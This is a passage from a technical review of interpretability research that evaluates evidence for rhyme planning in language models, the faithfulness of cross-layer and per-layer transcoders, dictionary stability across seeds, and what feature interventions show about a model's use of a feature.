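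The injections therefore show that Haiku can treat a word feature on the line break as the target of the next line. Suppression is better evidence that it normally does so, because it removes a feature that Haiku activated itself. A general association with carrots could explain why "rabbit" is active, but not why "habit" is also active, or why Haiku writes a line ending in "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed. However, the reported suppression results come from only this couplet, and the test on many poems used only injection.

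The finding that only the line break matters is also narrower than it sounds. There is nothing to suppress at positions where "rabbit" and "habit" are inactive. The test also covered the planned words, not the rhyme itself, which the graph places on the last word of the first line as well as on the line break. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations at that word. In most of the other models that researchers have tested, the last word of the first line is the position that matters.

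### Criteria for planning

Lindsey and colleagues did not set out in advance what results would count against planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed two criteria that a feature must meet:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's decoder vector promotes a word that the model will write later.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting that vector at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

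They call a case improvisation if a feature promotes the word but affects the output only just before the word appears. They label a case "can't say" if the word is already in the prompt or steering produces nonsense.

They applied the criteria to Gemma-2 (2B) using sparse autoencoders. Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes well, but no group of features met both criteria. The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so Gemma seems to have improvised, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do.

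The second criterion is somewhat easy to meet by accident. A strong enough disturbance can change the next word, the words after it and the ending without removing any plan, and excluding nonsense catches only the worst cases. Hanna and Ameisen set a harder test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They require an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
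- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". This is backward planning only if the representation also helps to cause the word "is", which is unlikely, since "is" would follow anyway. Hanna and Ameisen also reject the idea that a future word counts as planned if researchers can decode it from the model's activations. The future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict even though the model needs no plan.

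They began with a case where the context is a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested with transcoders, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest consistently chose "an" where needed. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying these features by five on prompts a model had got wrong made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features did not help.

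Hanna and Ameisen tested a rival explanation, that an "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly rather than through a planning circuit. They amplified the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planning features must work partly through other features, such as those that promote the articles.

A larger Qwen-3 model wrote the first lines of 985 couplets, and the five models completed them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. The graphs for successful rhymes in the larger models mostly showed little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyme.

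Hanna and Ameisen then set the rhyme features at the end of the first line to −3 times their activation and added the rhyme features from another couplet at 7 times their activation. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the forward condition.

To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, then had the model supply that word while steering it towards the new rhyme. If steering had produced lines better suited to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered lines, but it did about equally well after both. This is evidence against strong backward planning in these models, but it doesn't exclude a plan held in rhyme features that their identification rule missed, and the rule missed a fair number.

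The models did show signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a "say night" feature active before it wrote "in the night". Steering on such features in ordinary stories sometimes led models to write a whole phrase that suited the feature's word, and larger models did so more often.

The results for Haiku look stronger, since suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". But Lindsey and colleagues supported this with example lines. They did not measure whether the rewritten lines favoured the new ending, which Hanna and Ameisen tried to do for Qwen-3.

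### Tests without transcoders

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ing". To steer a model from one family to another, they took the average difference between its activations on the two sets of lines and added 1.5 times that difference to the residual stream at a single position. They estimated the differences on 85 lines per family and tested the steering on the other 20.

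Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 (9B) and Gemma-3 (27B). Few of the models tested so far use the line break the way Haiku seems to.

Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test for backward planning. They removed the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply the missing word. All 23 models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting from 1 billion parameters.

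The regeneration result conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's mostly negative result, though the two tests measure different things. A line can pass the regeneration test if only its last few words suit the rhyme, which is closer to the short-range planning they did find. The poem's subject could also help a line pass. First lines that end in "-ight" are probably often about night or light, so the second lines will be too, and "light" will then be a likely ending even if the model improvised. The chance rate doesn't control for the subject, because it comes from how often other rhyme families appear. The regeneration result therefore seems too weak to show that small models plan whole lines.

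Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the residual stream at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". For each model they used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair. When they replaced the state at every layer, the rhyme changed at these rates:

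| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (32B) | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 85% | 67% |

No other model exceeded 7% at the line break. Yet Ma and Rui used linear probes to decode the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each family. A model can therefore carry information about a rhyme at one position without later using it from that position, so decoding alone would have suggested planning at the line break in models that don't rely on what is encoded there.

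In Gemma-3 (27B), Ma and Rui traced the rhyme information to five attention heads that copy it from the last word to the line break. Patching only this route changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for the best single-layer patch at the line break. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five prompt pairs, but Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in this model, using a different method and different poems. These results are good evidence that some models can take the rhyme from the line break, though Ma and Rui did not test whether the rest of the line adapts to the new rhyme.

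Ma and Rui say their results leave open whether Gemma normally reads the line break or does so only when someone patches it. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also blocked attention to each position in Gemma-3 (27B) without injecting anything. The model still planned well when they blocked only the last word or only the line break, but not when they blocked both. Its regeneration scores were highest with neither blocked. The line break therefore seems to be one of two places this model gets the rhyme from.

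### Two later tests of the line break

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, after registering the decision criteria for the main experiments. One experiment injected a word's feature at the line break of a poem and had the model write the next line. Gemma-2 (2B) began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, but the word did not determine the rhyme at the end. In this model, then, injecting a word's feature makes the model write that word, but the word does not serve as a plan for the line.

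The experiment also shows that a reasonable measure of success can mislead. By the registered measure, 38 of the 720 steered lines ended in the injected word's rhyme group, compared with 21 without steering. When Jacopin later excluded every line that contained the injected word, the counts fell to 0 with steering and 17 without. Haiku's result on the 25 poems doesn't have this problem, because there the injected word came at the end of the line, where a planned rhyme word would go.

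Jacopin had found the features by searching for ones that promote rhyming words rather than by reading a graph, and they were usually inactive on the line break. The injection experiment could therefore have missed a plan held in other features. Jacopin then patched the whole state of the line break in Gemma-2 (2B), using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. This largely rules out planning at the line break for this model and these poems. Jacopin treats the result as limiting how far the finding for Haiku extends, not as refuting it.

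In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the original couplet with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered Opus with the difference between them at that position only.

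With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This test doesn't depend on a transcoder, so the planning result is unlikely to come entirely from faults in Haiku's dictionary. But the researchers, some of whom had worked on the original study, reused its prompt and knew which word to look for. Their example of a successful edit, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", keeps the first five words of the original line. The example is therefore better evidence that the line break influences the ending than that Opus builds the whole line around that ending.

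## Whether another decomposition finds the same mechanism

Most interventions, including the tests of rhyme planning in Haiku, use the same dictionary as the graph. If the dictionary has no feature for some step of the computation, the graph can't show that step and no intervention on features can test it. The interventions may still succeed, because the features before and after the missing step really are connected through it. A second decomposition of the same model could reveal the step, much as Hacking's second microscope could expose an artefact of the first, provided that the two don't share the same fault.

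### A toy model with a missing step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates the problem on a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

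e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If the two are the other way round, f = 1, and if they are equal, both neurons are at 0. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum e + f + g + h counts the pairs that differ, so i is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

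The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by working as a lookup table. Four of them each fire on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the final result directly into the second layer's output. The other four fire when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs. A graph built from this CLT would lead from the inputs to the answer in one step. A PLT trained on the same network was just as accurate, but its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and fire only when the whole expression is true, like the real neuron.

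When a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If a researcher removes e from the second layer's input, the sum falls to 1 and i falls to 0. The CLT predicts no change in i, because a first-layer feature writes it directly. This test exposes the fault, but a researcher looking at the graph would have no reason to try it. The more obvious test is to ablate the lookup feature, which would probably seem to confirm the graph, because i falls whether the intervention covers both layers or only the first. In the first case the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution to i by hand, and in the second the real neuron loses e and g.

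The training penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and one decoder vector of length 1. Adding a second vector of length 1, for a later layer, raises the concatenated length only to √2 (about 1.41). If the constant c is 1, the penalty rises from tanh(1) = 0.76 to tanh(1.41) = 0.89. A separate feature in the later layer, with the same activation and decoder length, would add another 0.76, about six times as much as the extra decoder vector adds.

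The penalty applies to the features active on an input, not to the total number in the dictionary, so a lookup table isn't penalized for needing a feature for every case. Four features for the four true inputs incur about the same penalty as one general feature for "both pairs differ", because either way only one feature is active at a time.

A close match between outputs therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has captured every step. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that certain circuits are absent from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. To rule out a poor decomposition as the explanation, it cites the replacement model's agreement with the original on 98.7% of tokens. But the toy CLT agrees with its original model on 100% of inputs and still lacks one of that model's circuits.

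### The MIT licence in Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers looked for signs of the same shortcut. They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLT, the number of active features was similar across layers, even though the researchers trained all its layers jointly to make the comparison fair.

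They then built graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2 (2B), using existing dictionaries. With the PLT, each layer's features contributed about equally to the top logit. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers. Some of this difference is harmless, because an early CLT feature is credited with everything it writes to later layers, even when the model is only repeating a signal. The Gemma dictionaries also come from different groups, so the GPT-2 comparison is cleaner.

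The most detailed case is a sentence in the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The PLT graph has two important groups of late features. One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they single out "sell". This suggests that Gemma still uses its general grammar features on the memorised text, along with some licence-specific ones.

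The CLT graph also has features for saying forms of "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or fire on everything. According to the CLT graph, then, Gemma simply looks up the text. The researchers searched the graph for a counterpart to the present-tense features and found none.

There is reasonable evidence that the present-tense features are not specific to the licence. They fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 controls. Steering them at −0.7 times their normal value changed "sell" to "selling", and on an invented licence it produced words such as "publishing" and "printing". A change from one verb form to another is too specific to be a general disruption. But this evidence supports only one step of the PLT's account, and the result on the invented licence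 doesn't show that the features are necessary for Gemma to produce the memorised one.

The researchers call the evidence from Gemma suggestive. Gemma might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the intermediate step would be an artifact of the PLT. They also note that a toy network with 16 inputs favours lookup tables, which may be infeasible when there are many more possible inputs. They did not examine attention.

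In comments on an online version of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the toy CLT and the original model give different outputs, for example values other than 1 and −1. Such inputs must exist because, as a − b and c − d vary freely, the original's output changes slope along some line segments, whereas the output of a single layer of features can only change slope along infinite lines. The reader cares about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would be the same on every input.

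Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT happened to miss one feature. That is a fair objection to a single case, and Lange answered that more examples were in preparation. A third reader had trained CLTs for Qwen-3 with a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths layer by layer, which removes the reduction in penalty that comes from joining them. This made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers, so that reduction is probably not the whole explanation. Extra decoder vectors could still add little to the penalty because tanh levels off.

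Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar disagreement in their 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long in the PLT graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph. One PLT path consisted of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT replaced with features in the first layer. This makes the CLT graph easier to read. But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph omits this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful if the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

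### Why the per-layer transcoder is not ground truth

It would be a mistake to settle such disagreements by always trusting the PLT. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that a transcoder for a single layer can also learn a mechanism that the layer doesn't have. The layer computes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features per input. Olah then trained it on data in which about 5% of the examples were copies of a single point p, which has 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p. The layer doesn't treat p specially, but using one feature for the whole point is sparser than using three for its parts.

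The new feature gives the right output through a different mechanism from the original layer's. Raising the first input slightly above 1 raises only the first output in the original layer, but raises the first three with the new feature. Olah therefore suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised point, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match in real models, where superposition probably blurs the Jacobian.

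This matters for the MIT licence, which is likely to appear many times in a transcoder's training data. Both kinds of transcoder could have memorised it, whether or not Gemma uses the same mechanism. When a graph seems to show memorisation, researchers need to check that it comes from the model and not the transcoder.

### Two-digit addition

Addition is a more encouraging case, because three groups have studied it with quite different methods. In the graph Ameisen and colleagues made for 36 + 59, separate paths handle the last digit and the size of the sum. They compare these paths with the work of Nikankin and colleagues, who studied individual neurons, and of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how models represent numbers.

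Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", in which neurons respond to simple properties of the inputs or the result, such as a range or a remainder, and together favour the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found low-dimensional subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserves much of the models' accuracy. They propose that the models use a "Clock" algorithm, which treats remainders as angles and adds them. To find the last digit of 6 + 9, for example, each unit counts as 36 degrees, so 6 becomes 216 degrees and 9 becomes 324. The sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which represents 5.

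| | CLT features | Neurons | Fourier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit and size | Separate paths | Heuristics for remainders and for ranges | Separate components for remainders and for size |
| Basic unit | Sets of cases, such as "6 and 9" | Properties of the inputs or the result | Angles and size |
| Links between steps | Lookup features feed sum features | A collection without a graph | Addition of angles |

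The methods both indicate that the models handle precise and approximate information in parallel and combine the two at the end. The neuron study didn't use a transcoder, so this shared result is unlikely to come from the CLT's training. However, Ameisen and colleagues knew the earlier results and adopted the neuron study's plots to interpret their features, so this isn't a blind replication.

The two accounts disagree on what the models do with the last digits. The CLT has lookup features for particular pairs of digits, while the Clock algorithm uses a single rule for all pairs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say in their joint review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because the training preserves information but not geometry. A smooth spiral of numbers could turn into many separate features. But the Fourier account is also incomplete, because some important CLT features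 respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which remainders and angles don't describe.

There is an argument, independent of any dictionary, that the models need some intermediate step. Suppose that one feature receives separate contributions from the two numbers and adds them up. Writing h(x, y) for its preactivation on x + y,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature exceeds its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also do so for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The lookup features are one way to solve this problem, but the argument doesn't show that they are the right one.

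### Open replications

Several groups outside Anthropic have reimplemented circuit tracing and, according to the joint review, have reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. The most relevant evidence is a test on a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out without a transcoder.

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found that particular MLP neurons promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) revisited this circuit with an earlier form of circuit tracing. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire then trained a CLT with about 590,000 features to test whether it would recover the mechanism.

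The two decompositions broadly agree. Information flows from the "11" to the last position, where the most influential features mostly promote larger numbers. But the neurons adjust to the starting year, and many of the features don't. The strongest input to "18" promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90. Another feature works only for starting years between 6 and 14. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favours small numbers, which is wrong for the task. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, and its example texts include the "and" in "pros and cons".

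Goodfire chose the features from the graph for a single prompt, whereas the neuron study combined many prompts, and doing the same might have filtered out some of the unexpected features. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation and did not intervene, so it isn't clear that the unexpected features contribute much to GPT-2's behavior. The CLT recovered the role of the late MLPs, but a researcher working only from its features would have inferred a set of special cases, while the neurons suggest a more general comparison.

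The joint review describes a similar puzzle. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. The reviewers don't know whether the models really combine these rough features or whether the transcoder has split up one rhyme feature.

Replications on other models can expose coding mistakes and findings peculiar to one model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, should make more replications possible. But most replications, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same graph algorithm and dictionaries trained with a similar objective. If sparse dictionaries systematically turn smooth rules into lists of cases, all of these studies will find lists of cases.

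The usual quality scores don't solve this. The replacement score measures how much of a graph's influence on the output comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. In the joint review's experiments on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (1B), CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs. But the toy CLT has no errors, so it would get a perfect score despite the missing step.

### Different sizes and seeds

Even dictionaries of the same kind can give different results. Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders for a single layer, so it applies to transcoders only by analogy.

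Two decompositions can disagree because their dictionaries differ in size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares small and large dictionaries by transferring features from one to the other. Some features in the larger dictionary are versions of features in the smaller one, while others capture something the smaller one missed. The paper also breaks single features down into more basic ones. It concludes that probably no one size is correct for all purposes and recommends trying several. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for saying "during" became more specialised as their CLTs grew.

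Dictionaries also depend on the random seed that sets their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other dictionary. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 (8B) shared only 30% of their features, and dictionaries of about 33,000 trained on Pythia (160M) shared 42%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

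Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary fires on characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore not evidence that another training run would find the feature. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and less with larger dictionaries. The second result is a problem for circuit tracing, where larger dictionaries usually capture more of the computation.

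Separately trained dictionaries agree more when features are weighted by importance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their rarity.

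Together, the unstable features span much the same subspace in each run, so they aren't just noise. The runs seem to divide that subspace along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic model, where the dictionaries recovered the subspace but not the individual features in it.

Claims about groups of features should therefore be more robust than claims about single features. If each feature had a 30% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, a mechanism with three steps and one feature per step would reappear with probability 0.3³, or about 3%. If each step had six features and needed only one of them, the probability would be (1 − 0.7⁶)³, or about 69%. Real features are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a "Texas" step could reappear with a different seed even if most of its features did not. The studies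 of seeds compare features rather than whole mechanisms, so they don't test this directly.

### Choosing a cross-check

The value of a second method depends on which fault it is meant to rule out. Retraining with a new seed can show that a feature was an accident of one training run, but a fault caused by the training objective will probably recur. A per-layer transcoder can reveal a step that a cross-layer transcoder skipped, but both favour sparse explanations and may memorise the same repeated text.

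| Check | What it shares with the original graph | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of dictionary, new seed | Objective, architecture and training data | Features that depend on initial weights |
| PLT in place of a CLT | Sparsity, and usually fixed attention patterns | Steps that cross-layer features skip |
| Ablating neurons | The hypothesis | Steps missing from the dictionary |
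| Swapping whole activations between prompts | The hypothesis | Information at the wrong layer or position |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | The hypothesis | Mechanisms that would generalise differently |

The last three don't depend on the dictionary, as long as the researcher doesn't use its features to choose the neurons, layers or inputs. They are also coarser. Most neurons are polysemantic, so ablating them can damage more than the step in question. Swapping whole activations, as Ma and Rui did for rhymes, moves everything the model stores at that place. Copying the activations at "Oakland" into the Dallas prompt would carry over the city as well as California, so an answer of "Sacramento" couldn't show whether the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The dictionary-based swap changed only the state features, so it was more specific, but it depended on those features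 being labelled correctly.

Behavioural predictions are the most independent, since they need no access to the model's internals, but different mechanisms often produce the same behaviour. They work best when competing accounts imply different behaviour on a particular input. For example, if GPT-2 relied on a feature that works only for starting years from 6 to 14, its accuracy might change at the edges of that range, but there would be no reason to expect this if it used a general comparison.

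Researchers could test the MIT licence example in the same way as the toy model, by breaking the link between layers. They could use ordinary sentences, and no dictionary, to estimate the direction that separates present-tense verbs from other forms. On the licence text, they could then remove this direction only from the later MLPs' input, leaving it in the residual stream that determines the logits. If "sell" became much less likely, the later layers must be using the information, as the PLT graph suggests. If nothing changed, that would support the CLT's account, although the model might also be storing the verb form in a direction the researchers had missed.

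## What a successful intervention shows about the mechanism

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped answering "Austin". This was an effect on Haiku itself, and the method did not fully guarantee it in advance. It could mean that Haiku normally relies on these features to find the capital, or only that a hard enough push on them disturbs the answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish four claims that a researcher might make about a feature:

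| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks a concept | It separates new inputs with the concept from those without it |
| Control | Editing the feature changes a behaviour | The behaviour changes as predicted when the feature reaches a known value |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour | Copying its value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't |
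| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Taking the natural value away, or restoring it after damage earlier in the model |

Most published interventions on features support the claim that a feature controls a behaviour. This doesn't imply that the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, or that the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour. Sufficiency and use don't imply each other either. For example, a feature may be able to produce a behaviour that the model usually produces in another way.

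### Why researchers steer so hard

A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs. Circuit-tracing experiments often set features outside this range. For example, JumpReLU never returns a negative number, so a researcher who sets the "Texas" feature to −2 times its normal activation gives it a value that no input could produce.

Interventions can push injected features just as far above their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, while suppressing a group of antonym features and injecting synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt when they injected the synonym features at six times their activation in the synonym prompt, which they call an "unnatural strength". The swap began to work at about four times, with little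 difference between the languages.

The developers of circuit tracing describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph is right about what the features do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Haiku carries three units of "Texas" signal, one from the "Texas" features and two from error terms and overlooked features. Setting the features to zero leaves two units in place, while setting them to −2 times their normal value leaves 2 − 2 = 0. More generally, if the features carry a share f of the signal, setting them to 1 − 1/f times their normal value cancels all of it, and setting them to 1/f times that value recreates it from nothing. An injection at six times the normal activation would be about right for features that carry a sixth of the signal.

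On this account, the edit sets the features to extreme values, but the total signal in the model ends up at a normal level. Che and Li raise a different possibility, that a large edit activates later pathways the model does not ordinarily use. For example, some neurons might respond to the "synonym" direction only at strengths that no prompt produces.

Both explanations predict that the swap will fail at normal strength and succeed at high strength, so its success does not favour either. General disruption is unlikely because the answers are in the right language, but an unusual pathway could also have a specific effect. To test between the explanations, a researcher could estimate the direction of the whole signal from ordinary prompts, without the dictionary, and check whether the edited state lies within the usual range along that direction.

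### A feature that steers only outside its range

Che and Li tested two published features at values taken from ordinary inputs. Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found the features with a sparse autoencoder in Google's Gemma 2 (2B), while studying how a model represents whether it knows about an entity, meaning a person or thing. They used basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature fires more on known entities and the other on unknown ones. The unknown-entity feature seemed to explain why the model sometimes declines to answer, which Che and Li call abstention.

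The evidence for association held up on 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside for testing. The known-entity feature had an average score of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. The score is the chance that a feature ranks a random known entity and a random unknown entity in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

Control held up too. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the published form of steering raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%, with a rise of at least 42 points for each type of entity. (The simpler scoring rule of the original study, which looks for set phrases, would have put the steered rate at 92.3%.)

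That steering drives the feature to about 118. On a new sample of 400 questions, its median unedited score was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7. Che and Li set it either to roughly the 95th percentile of its natural values or to the value that steering reaches:

| Condition | Feature value | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| High target | 117.8 | 49.0% |

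The natural target added 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. A weak edit does not explain this result. The feature's encoder picks up only about 28% of what its decoder writes, so Che and Li wrote about 3.5 times as much along the decoder direction to reach the value they wanted.

The 1.5 points are best compared with the 12.0 points from the high target, not the 46 points from steering. Both targets apply only to the last token of the entity's name, whereas the published steering also edits everything after it in the prompt. Even the high target adds only 12.0 points at that one token, so much of the 46 probably comes from editing more tokens. A natural value written at all of the tokens might also have had a larger effect.

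A second experiment used a natural change of input, replacing a rare alias such as "BFP4F" with a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free". Over 500 pairs of names, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The residual stream at the name therefore contained the relevant information, but this feature did not carry it.

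These null results would mean little if edits within the natural range never had an effect. To check, Che and Li estimated a direction for refusing instructions and set the model's position along it to the average for prompts that ask for a refusal. Refusals rose by 29 points on 100 new prompts.

### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure sufficiency and use, Che and Li pair a target input c₁, where they expect more of the behaviour, with a matched comparison input c₀. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the feature has value z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited inputs:

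Δ = E[ Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀) ]

Installation puts the target's value into the comparison input, and removal does the reverse:

installation = E[ Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀) ] / Δ

removal = E[ Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀) ] / Δ

Rescue starts with a damaging edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher leaves this edit in place and restores the feature to its natural value. If Y_U is the behaviour after the damage and Y_UR the behaviour after the restoration, then

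rescue = E[ Y_UR − Y_U ] / E[ Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U ]

Installation measures sufficiency. For use, Che and Li take the larger of removal and rescue, because either test can miss a real dependence.

They applied the tests to the two entity features and to two "dense" directions, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3.1 (8B). A dense direction is the difference between a model's average residual stream on unknown entities and its average on known ones, computed without a dictionary. Finally, they tested a set of 147 features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had identified in Pythia (70M), a very small model, as responsible for matching a verb to its subject ("the nurse is", "the nurses are").

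| Candidate | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

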